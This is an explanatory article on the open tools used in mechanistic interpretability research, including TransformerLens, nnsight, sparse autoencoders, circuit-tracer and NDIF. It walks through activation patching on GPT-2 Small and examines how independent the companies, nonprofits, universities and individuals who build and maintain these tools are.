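# Who builds the open tools for studying the insides of AI models: independent researchers and company labs

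## What a researcher needs in order to study a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which people examine and change the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out how it computes its answers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of this research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers choose how to train such a model, but they do not write the procedures it ends up using and usually cannot say what those procedures are. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that understanding these procedures better would let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous processing and predict how they will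 act in untested situations.

A researcher needs a model she is allowed to inspect, software that can access its internal numbers, and often a ready-made index of what those numbers represent. Company labs, universities, nonprofits and independent researchers have all built some of this, and much of it is free to download.

### Weights, layers and activations

The standard model for this kind of research is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by 2026 standards, and an ordinary laptop can run it. People still download it about ten million times a month, according to the *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

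GPT-2 Small consists of 124 million learned numbers, called weights. OpenAI trained the model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a large body of web text, while an automatic procedure adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with a copy of them can run, inspect and alter the model.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them at a time. It looks up a starting vector for each token in the input, a list of 768 numbers by the settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, where 12 "heads" carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces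 the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. If $h^{l}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the attention output and $f^{l}$ the feed-forward output, then

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but a late layer can use what an early layer added to it. After the twelfth layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

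Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input, including every intermediate state of the residual stream and the output of every attention head. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. The computer normally discards them as the calculation proceeds, so researchers need software that saves them.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small handles sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the last word, the recipient's name, is missing. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task became a standard exercise and was still the subject of *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, a free library for reading and changing activations,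 uses the same task for a short experiment in the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The experiment aims to find where the model holds the information about who is giving, and so who is receiving, at each stage.

The researcher first loads the weights, which takes one line of code. She then runs the model on a "clean" sentence, "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and records all the model's activations. The correct next word is John. The logit for John is 4.276 higher than the logit for Mary, which makes John about 72 times as probable. She then runs the model on a "corrupted" sentence, which changes one word so that John gives the milk. The difference falls to −2.738, which makes Mary about 15 times as probable as John.

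Now she makes the replacement. The model runs on the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen layer and one chosen token the software overwrites the residual stream with the 768 numbers saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then carry on as usual from the altered state. To compare the outputs, Nanda takes the new logit difference $d$ and puts it on a scale between the two earlier ones:

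$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A result of 0 means the replacement did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for John. Repeating this for every layer and every token takes about two hundred runs. In the early layers, only a replacement at the giver's name has any effect, because that is the only word that differs. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting the first layer as 0) then move the information to the final token, where the model uses it to predict the name.

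Any such change to an activation during a run is an intervention, and this kind is called activation patching. A cruder kind sets an activation to zero. When Nanda did that to a single head in the first layer, the model's average prediction error on a sample sentence rose from 3.999 to 5.453.

Interventions give causal evidence, but it is narrow. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a patch can only locate what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences here are in English and describe a gift, so the experiment can't identify the parts of the model that handle English or giving. The direction of copying also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the ones they replace.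 The two tests can disagree, partly because of the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. These supply the right name only when the usual heads are disabled, so a head that normally contributes a lot can look less important than it is.

### What a chat window leaves out

Someone who has only a chat interface can type in both sentences and compare the replies, but she cannot record or replace an activation. The model runs on the company's computers, which hold the activations briefly in memory, and the interface can't send them out or accept 768 substitute numbers. Commercial programming interfaces don't provide intermediate activations either, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). Some do report the probabilities of output words, which helps with certain tests of a model's weaknesses. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous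 AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes mechanistic interpretability among the techniques that require white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's activations or weights.

A researcher can study a model's internals without her own copy of the weights. The model's owner could run approved experiments on its own machines and send back the results, an arrangement known as structured access. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for a version in which the outsider can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have built a similar service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets a researcher write an experiment on her own computer and have a remote server run it inside a large model. NDIF hosts models whose weights are public, but the same method would work on a model with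 secret weights if its owner agreed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows where information sits, but 768 numbers are still hard to read. One might hope that each number stood for one thing. In practice a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from a proposed explanation called superposition. On this hypothesis a model stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but the model can tolerate that as long as only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find those directions. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

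$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, with one entry for the strength of each feature. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its strength. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are the SAE's own weights, and training adjusts them to make this quantity small:

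$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the feature strengths and so penalises the SAE for using many features at once. The researcher sets $\lambda$, which involves a trade-off. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a high value leaves few features active but loses information, while a low value gives an accurate copy whose features are harder to interpret. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. An SAE's copy can lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

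The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds can be quite easy to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responded mainly to apostrophes, and when they removed it, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that follows in a word like "let's". But a plausible label is weaker evidence than it looks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and argue that researchers need separate tests for whether a description fits a feature, whether the model uses that feature and whether the feature is good for some practical task. They cite work in which SAEs trained on randomised models got overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones, in at least several settings. A transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, learns to predict a layer's output from its input through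 sparse features, so its features describe how the layer transforms information.

### Infrastructure and its suppliers

The set of features that an SAE or transcoder learns is called a dictionary, and it fits one place in one model. Covering a whole model means training a new dictionary for every layer, often with more weights than the layer itself has. Few researchers want to repeat that for each study, so they share dictionaries along with other resources. Interpretability infrastructure here means the resources that many studies reuse, and there are four kinds. Instrumentation libraries, such as TransformerLens, let researchers record and replace a model's activations. Model suites, such as Pythia from the nonprofit EleutherAI, are sets of related models released together, often with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Shared dictionaries are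 the third kind, and include Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained for its own Gemma models. Hosted services let people run experiments or browse features on somebody else's computers. Examples are NDIF and Neuronpedia, a website that displays dictionaries.

Code released with a single paper differs from a general tool, though the border is not sharp. Cunningham and colleagues published their code for the narrower purpose of letting readers replicate the experiments. Three tests help to tell the two apart: whether strangers use the code for questions its developers never had in mind, whether someone keeps it useful by fixing faults and adding new models, and whether the documentation lets a newcomer get started without writing to the developers. Much research code was never meant to pass these tests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the traditional practice as writing custom modifications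 of a network for each experiment.

None of the four kinds is much use without a model to study, and some models are more open than others. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its maker may withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's product or programming interface, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the leading commercial models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in this group. GPT-2 Small is open-weight but not fully open, because OpenAI never released the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train it. Outside researchers can study the model's internals but can't search that text for the source of something the model learned.

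Companies supply most of the models, while the dictionaries come from a wider mix of builders. In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models, of which companies had made 37, including 18 from Google DeepMind and 12 from Alibaba. Two nonprofits, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, had made the other three. Company teams built some of the site's dictionaries, a group at Fudan University built others, and many carry one person's name. This suggests that outsiders can make most of their own tools but must use models that others provide. If so, companies would largely decide what outside safety research can examine.

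There is some evidence that companies' decisions are not the only limit on what outside researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Much stronger open-weight models were available by then, and the team suspects that engineering and computing costs kept researchers from using them. We should therefore ask who supplies each kind of infrastructure, with what funding and on what terms, before asking whether the suppliers' choices limit what outsiders can learn.

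## What makes a builder independent

Many of the people who build these tools are independent of the big AI companies in one respect but rely on them in another. A researcher living on a charity's grant may study a model that Google made, and a university group may use computers that a company helped pay for. Whether a builder counts as independent can depend on at least five things: who employs them, who pays for the work, who owns the computers, who chose the research question, and who made the model under study.

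### Five ways to be independent

The employer is the organisation that had the builder under contract during the work. Staff pages and programme rules usually identify it. The affiliation printed on a paper is less reliable because it may be a job the author took afterwards. The payer is whoever covered living and research costs, and most academic papers name their sponsors at the end. The owner of the computers may be neither the employer nor the payer, since researchers often use grants to rent machines from a cloud company. Whoever proposed the project before work began chose the question, which is the hardest of the five to check because few papers record where an idea came from. The maker of the model is the organisation that trained the weights, and the model's download page nearly always names it.

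A project is often independent in some ways but not in others. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a free library for training transcoders. The work is independent by employer and mostly by funding. Most of the team work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany or the University of Toronto, and their sponsors include the German research ministry and three philanthropic funders. They trained a transcoder on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and they thank the governments of Ontario and Canada, and companies that sponsor Toronto's Vector Institute, for some of the project's resources. But the team was reproducing a method that Anthropic invented, on models from OpenAI and Meta. One reason they give for writing the library is that Anthropic has kept its own training code private.

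The table gives the usual answers for seven kinds of builder, though individual projects depart from them.

| Builder | Employer | Payer | Computers | Research question | Model studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual on a grant | None | Grantmaker | Own or rented | The individual | Usually a company's |
| Volunteer group or nonprofit (EleutherAI, Decode Research) | The nonprofit; none for volunteers | Grants and donations | Rented or donated | The group, often with partners | EleutherAI's own, or a company's |
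| University group | University | Public and private grants | University, public or sponsored | The group | Usually a company's |
| Government institute (UK AI Security Institute) | Government | Taxpayers | Public or rented | The institute | Companies', some before release |
| Interpretability company (Goodfire) | The company | Investors and customers | Own or rented | The company and its customers | Usually another company's |
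| Company fellowship | None, or a university | The company | On the company's budget | Mentors propose, fellows choose | Open models from any maker |
| Team inside a frontier company | The company | The company | The company's | The company | Usually its own |

An individual working on a grant is closest to being independent in the everyday sense. Joseph Bloom called himself "independently funded" in an old profile on the funding site Manifund, when he was one of two people maintaining TransformerLens. A nonprofit also sets its own agenda, but much of its work can be on things that companies release. For example, Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, used the Manifund proposal *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* to seek money for computing. It wanted to make 40 million web pages describing features from dictionaries that Google DeepMind had released.

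The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. Bloom, who runs its Model Transparency team, argues that this gives staff good incentives because they can't have significant conflicts of interest. He adds that many senior people could work at a frontier company but have chosen not to, so they have little reason to please one. He concedes that junior staff may hope for such a job, and he made this argument while recruiting for the institute. The team releases some of its own material, including code and model checkpoints that Sid Black and two colleagues posted online. It needed OpenAI's cooperation when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, before its release.

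Goodfire does interpretability research as a business and advertises partnerships with companies developing AI models, so a firm whose model it might examine is also a possible customer. Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind (2025) released for Google's own Gemma 3 models, is at the far end of the table, where the answer to all five questions is the same company.

### The case of circuit-tracer

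Company fellowships are harder to classify as independent or not. One example is circuit-tracer, a free library that came out of such a fellowship in May 2025. It produces attribution graphs, which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes as partly revealing the steps a model took to reach an output.

To make one, the software pairs the feed-forward part of every layer with a transcoder. It then freezes the parts of the calculation that aren't simple sums. These are mainly the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the rescaling of vectors between layers. With these held at the values they took on this particular prompt, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of what came before it. The direct contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

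$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, e_t^{\top} J \, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $J$ is a matrix describing how the frozen model carries that direction forward, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target responds to. An older method switched off each feature in turn and needed a separate run for every one. Here, one backward calculation gives every contribution to a given target. The finished graph runs from the input tokens, through the features, to at most ten likely next tokens, and the software prunes the weak links. It also includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

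Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tried *circuit-tracer* on Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, using a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin, which suggests that the model first identified the state. To check, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their original value. Austin's probability fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the top answer at 30%.

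That is decent causal evidence about one prompt, but the graphs have gaps. The method freezes attention, so it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Sometimes so much of the graph runs through error nodes that the important steps are missing.

Several organisations contributed to the library. Staff at Anthropic invented the method and first used it on their own closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the open version as Anthropic Fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia, with Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges leading the work. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and the code ran on TransformerLens.

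Anthropic said that its first cohort of fellows, due to start in March 2025, would "not be officially employed by Anthropic". The paper lists Hanna's affiliation as the University of Amsterdam but Piotrowski's as Anthropic, so a printed affiliation is poor evidence of who employed someone during a project. Anthropic offered each fellow in that cohort $2,100 a week, and a budget of about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. By 2026 it had raised the weekly stipend to $3,850.

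The fellows were implementing Anthropic's method under two of the people who had developed it, so the question came from Anthropic, at least in substance. Anthropic now says that mentors in the programme pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them. But the models came from Google, Meta and Alibaba, because Anthropic's terms limited the first cohort to public programming interfaces and open-source models. Overall, circuit-tracer looks like a company project carried out by people who were not on its payroll.

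Upkeep of the circuit-tracer library has since moved further outside Anthropic. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) still call it Anthropic's library but credit its new version to Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF and David Chanin of Decode Research. The recommended citation on the *circuit-tracer* page of PyPI, the main index of Python software, now places the code in Decode Research's account.

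### What outsiders did with it

When circuit-tracer was released, it came with examples on two small models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. By November 2025 Hanna and colleagues had tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, whereas earlier open software had stopped at 2 billion. The version on PyPI lists a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights. People without suitable hardware can make graphs on Neuronpedia, where users had made almost 5,000 by June 2025, by the site's own count.

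In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In it Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own version of the method. EleutherAI released its code, while Goodfire kept its version in-house. The new versions reproduced many of the original findings, along with some components that nobody could interpret. Anthropic's own researchers were among the review's main authors, so it is not an outside assessment. But because the code was written separately, a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the results.

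Goodfire tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* concludes that the method can find interesting structure with little human guidance. Some features behaved as expected, such as promoting larger numbers when the first year ended close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The result also differed somewhat from the 2023 account of the same behaviour by Hanna and two colleagues, perhaps because transcoders tend to break a calculation into very specific features.

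The five organisations also shared the work of comparing designs. Four teams divided up eleven types of transcoder and found that cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer and not just their own, generally gave better graphs (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that all these designs have limits. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, whereas the graphs for addition show something more like a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues also found the behaviours of small open models less exciting than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

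Circuit-tracer counts as infrastructure because many different kinds of outside builders have used or extended it. CLT-Forge uses it to compute its graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists an extension from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, that adds attention to the graphs, which addresses one of the gaps above. It also mentions transcoders from Meta and a tool that looks for recurring patterns in the graphs, built by Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning. Other researchers have applied the general method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a Gemma 3 model that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1, which generates images.

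### People who changed sides

One person's answers to the five questions can change within a couple of years. After working as a grant-funded researcher, Bloom wrote SAELens, a library for training SAEs, and co-founded Decode Research. He then joined the UK AISI. Neel Nanda mentored him at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, according to its profile *Joseph Bloom*. Nanda had co-written Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits, then left the company and wrote TransformerLens because he found the open tools for independent research poor. He now leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind.

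Samuel Marks co-wrote NNsight and an early open library for training dictionaries, and by the start of 2025 Anthropic was listing him as a possible mentor for its fellows. Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper lists as authors Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the 2023 SAE paper described earlier, and Callum McDougall, who wrote a free viewer for features. Their authorship doesn't show on what terms they worked on it.

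These moves look bad for outside research if skilled people are the scarce resource. Companies can pay more and offer better models, so an independent project may lose its maintainer just as others come to depend on it. Fellowships can also serve as a recruiting channel. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's programme, and the company reports that over 35% of past fellows joined it full-time. If Bloom is right that people who want a company job have a reason to please the company, some fellows presumably do too, and this could affect which questions they pick.

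The counterargument is that people share what they learn inside companies with those outside. Nanda's library drew on his experience at a company, and he later trained an outsider who maintained it. When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, its staff also spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly, according to Lin, whose organisation was among those helped. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows move into safety work elsewhere.

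We can't use the 35% figure to choose between these readings, because it doesn't show how many of those people had been building public tools beforehand. A better test is whether a tool survives when its author leaves. SAELens has survived. Chanin now develops it at Decode Research, and in July 2026 Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* reported a surge of contributions from volunteers. On this evidence, the fear of a drain is overstated for tools backed by an organisation but still reasonable for those that depend on one person. Labs return knowledge selectively, however. Anthropic published its tracing method and helped others use it, but Draye and colleagues still had to write their own training software.

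### Who gets the credit

Who counts as a member of this field depends partly on community, as well as on employers and grants. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied the insides of language models for years with little contact. They find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest is research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one is any study of a model's internals. The other two are social. One covers any work by a particular community, whatever its methods, and the other covers all interpretability research.

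The older community came from natural language processing, the academic study of how computers handle language. Its members were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP. Chris Olah coined the newer term, "mechanistic interpretability", in 2020 while working on image models at OpenAI, to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. The approach was new in research on image models, but members of his group then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models, where academics already had similar aims and methods. Many newcomers came from outside the discipline, often because they feared AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publishing for fear of speeding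 up AI.

As a result, each side missed work by the other, and some ideas were credited to the wrong papers. For example, an influential guide by Nanda attributed activation patching, the technique from the John and Mary experiment, to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also list academic work on sparse encodings from several years before SAEs became popular. Both have published in the older field, and most of the complaints they quote come from that side, but the dates of the papers are easy to check.

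The distinction has since become less clear because charities linked to effective altruism have given out millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, which gives academics a reason to use the name for work they might once have called something else. A count of "mechanistic" builders will therefore probably miss some early university work and include some later work that has been relabelled. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that mechanistic researchers' interest in conferences had not extended to specialised language-processing venues. But Google DeepMind's team published Gemma Scope at one such venue, BlackboxNLP, that year, and Hanna and Piotrowski presented circuit-tracer there in 2025.

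## Software libraries for reading and changing activations

Patching GPT-2 Small takes only a few lines of code with an instrumentation library. Without one, a researcher would use hooks in PyTorch, the programming framework behind most open language models. A hook is a small function that she can attach to any component of a model. When the component finishes its calculation, PyTorch passes the result to the hook, which can save the numbers or return different ones for the rest of the model to use. Hooks are enough for patching, but she has to find the right component in somebody else's code, write a hook for each place she wants to examine, and remove them all afterwards. She has to redo much of this for a model with a different layout.

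Large companies built some of the early tools for looking inside neural networks, though not mainly for language models. Google researchers released Lucid in 2018 for studying image models. It generates pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron, which gives a clue to what the neuron detects. Facebook followed in 2019 with Captum, a PyTorch library for attribution, which means estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the output. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) still include Captum among the libraries they compare with their own. Attribution of this kind can show that the word "Mary" influenced an answer, but finding out which layer carried the name to the end of the sentence requires access to the activations.

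### Anthropic's Garcon

Hooks work well when a model fits on one computer. By 2021 Anthropic was training models that it had to spread over several machines, and a researcher working in a notebook (an interactive page for running code) had no obvious way to attach a hook to them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's solution, a tool of the same name that kept the model running on a server. The researcher connected to the server from her notebook, chose one of the named "probe points" inside the model and sent a function to run there. When the model reached that point, Garcon ran the function on the activation. If the function returned new numbers, the model continued with those.

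The important choice was to send the researcher's code to the server that holds the activations, because a large model produces far too many activations to save them all or send them over a network. For example, to find the ten tokens that most strongly activate each neuron across millions of passages, a function on the server can keep a running top ten for each neuron and discard the rest. Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning the full activations for every passage would have been orders of magnitude slower.

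Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems. The interpretability team used it for nearly all its work, even on models small enough not to need it. Popular models stayed loaded on the servers, so new experiments could start almost immediately.

Anthropic described its tool without releasing the code, so outsiders in 2021 had a good design to copy but no software to install. Elhage and colleagues explained that their version was closely tied to the company's own models and machines, and they invited other labs to get in touch.

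Garcon also required its users to trust one another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that it ran whatever code a user sent, which makes it unsafe for strangers to share one running model. Elhage and colleagues let several people connect to the same server, which is reasonable among coworkers, but a public service would need stricter limits on user code.

### TransformerLens and its maintainers

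Neel Nanda helped write the Garcon description, then left Anthropic and tried doing research on his own. On the TransformerLens home page, he recalls that he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was excellent free software for using and training models but very little for studying how they worked. His library, TransformerLens, dates from 2022 and took its core features from Garcon's interface. He credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garcon.

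Anthropic needed Garcon for its largest models, whereas Nanda wanted people outside the industry to be able to study small ones in a free online notebook. He didn't need Garcon's remote server, but he kept the idea of named access points. In TransformerLens, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` referred to the residual stream entering the first layer of any supported model, so a researcher could often run an experiment written for GPT-2 on another model by changing only the model's name.

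This made the library good for teaching. Callum McDougall used it for the interpretability exercises in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, and many newcomers started there. It also became a component of other tools, including circuit-tracer. In 2025 Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, supporting a funding request on Manifund, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta's research division and the safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

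Joseph Bloom maintained the library after Nanda, and in March 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background. He started part-time in April and in the first month merged about 30 proposed changes from around 20 people. Many of these had been waiting for quite some time, apparently because nobody had been free to review them. Meyer also removed the library's recently added SAE code and directed users to Bloom's SAELens.

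Meyer later needed to step back, and Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) says that he is also a software engineer and knew Meyer from an earlier job. The library has continued without its author, Nanda, who wrote on Manifund in 2025 that he hadn't worked on it for a while. But Bloom found Meyer in a chat and Meyer found Larson through work, which is a rather precarious way to find maintainers for a library that hundreds of projects depend on.

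### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Nanda's TransformerLens library originally converted each model's published weights to fit its own single implementation of a language model, so every model had the same parts under the same names. This implementation replaced the code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. That library holds the standard code for most open models, with separate code for each architecture, or type of design.

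Someone had to write and check a conversion for each new architecture, which according to Larson was the biggest problem with the first two versions. Version 2 supported about two dozen model families at launch, and the list of requests kept growing.

Rewriting can also change the numbers. Some of the changes are mistakes. Meyer named getting the logits to match Hugging Face's as one of the two main difficulties in adding models. Others were deliberate, because TransformerLens simplified the weights as it loaded them. GPT-2 rescales each token's vector before every attention and feed-forward part, a step called LayerNorm:

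$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the vector's entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The lists $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$. Since one simple calculation directly follows another, the library can merge ("fold") the learned parts of LayerNorm into the next step:

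$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

Both sides are equal, so the model makes the same predictions, apart from tiny rounding errors. But a researcher who reads the vector just after LayerNorm will get different numbers, because the model now applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ later.

TransformerLens also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the stream's average would be zero from the start. LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway, so this doesn't change the model's predictions. For example, if the original stream held (3, 1, 2), the altered one would hold (1, −1, 0), and LayerNorm turns both into the same vector. A similar adjustment at the end of the model shifts all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities.

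These changes make some analyses cleaner, such as measuring how much one attention head adds to the logit for "John", but they cause problems when people combine tools. If an SAE was trained on vectors like (3, 1, 2) from the original residual stream, giving it (1, −1, 0) instead may produce different features, so two teams could disagree about a model because they loaded it differently.

The alternative is to leave the original code in place and wrap it, which means adding access points around its components. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues at Northeastern University took this approach in their nnsight library. The researcher opens a block of code called a trace and writes instructions as though she already had the activations. The library then applies each instruction when the activations it needs become available. In one demonstration, the team set three neurons in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights)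 to 10 while the model processed "The truth is the", and the model produced "lie" instead of "truth". The change took three lines of code in nnsight and six with ordinary hooks.

The 2024 version of nnsight stored each experiment as a graph, a list of operations with links showing which result feeds into which. The links had to run forwards, so a researcher couldn't use a value from layer 20 to alter layer 5 in the same run. A researcher can send the graph to the NDIF service by adding one setting. Because the service receives a description of the experiment and not arbitrary code, several unrelated users can share one copy of a model. This dealt with the weakness that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saw in Garcon.

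Libraries that wrap a model's existing code preserve its numerical outputs, but the names of its parts then vary from model to model. In Hugging Face's code, the layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama are at `model.model.layers`. Dumas (2025) describes having to choose between original outputs and uniform names as a fundamental trade-off in existing tools. His library, *nnterp*, avoids it by building on nnsight and renaming the parts as a model loads, so that `layers_output[5]` works for GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and others. He wrote it while at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and MATS.

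Dumas also found that updates to wrapped code can break the research code that relies on it. Version 4.54 of Transformers changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. Previously, each layer returned a bundle of items, and researchers' code took the first to get the activations. After the update, the layer returned the activations on their own, so the same code selected only the first prompt in a batch. The code didn't crash, but Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments and that nnterp's automatic tests caught it on the first day. The tests check, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that an intervention affects the output. He describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler faults.

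TransformerLens switched to wrapping with version 3, in April 2026. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's code and uses an adapter for each architecture to map the parts onto common names. At launch it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models; Meyer had put the number of models for version 2 at 200. Larson's team has not checked all 9,000, but a public table lists the models the team has verified from end to end.

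Version 3 of TransformerLens also leaves a model's weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old processing. The migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. Anyone comparing new results with a paper from before 2026 should check which setting each one used.

| Library | How it gets access | Common names? | Same activations as Hugging Face? |
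|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Rewrites the model | Yes | No, by default |
| nnsight | Wraps the original | No | Yes |
| nnterp | Renames parts on top of nnsight | Yes | Yes |
| TransformerLens 3 | Wraps the original, with adapters | Yes | Yes, by default |

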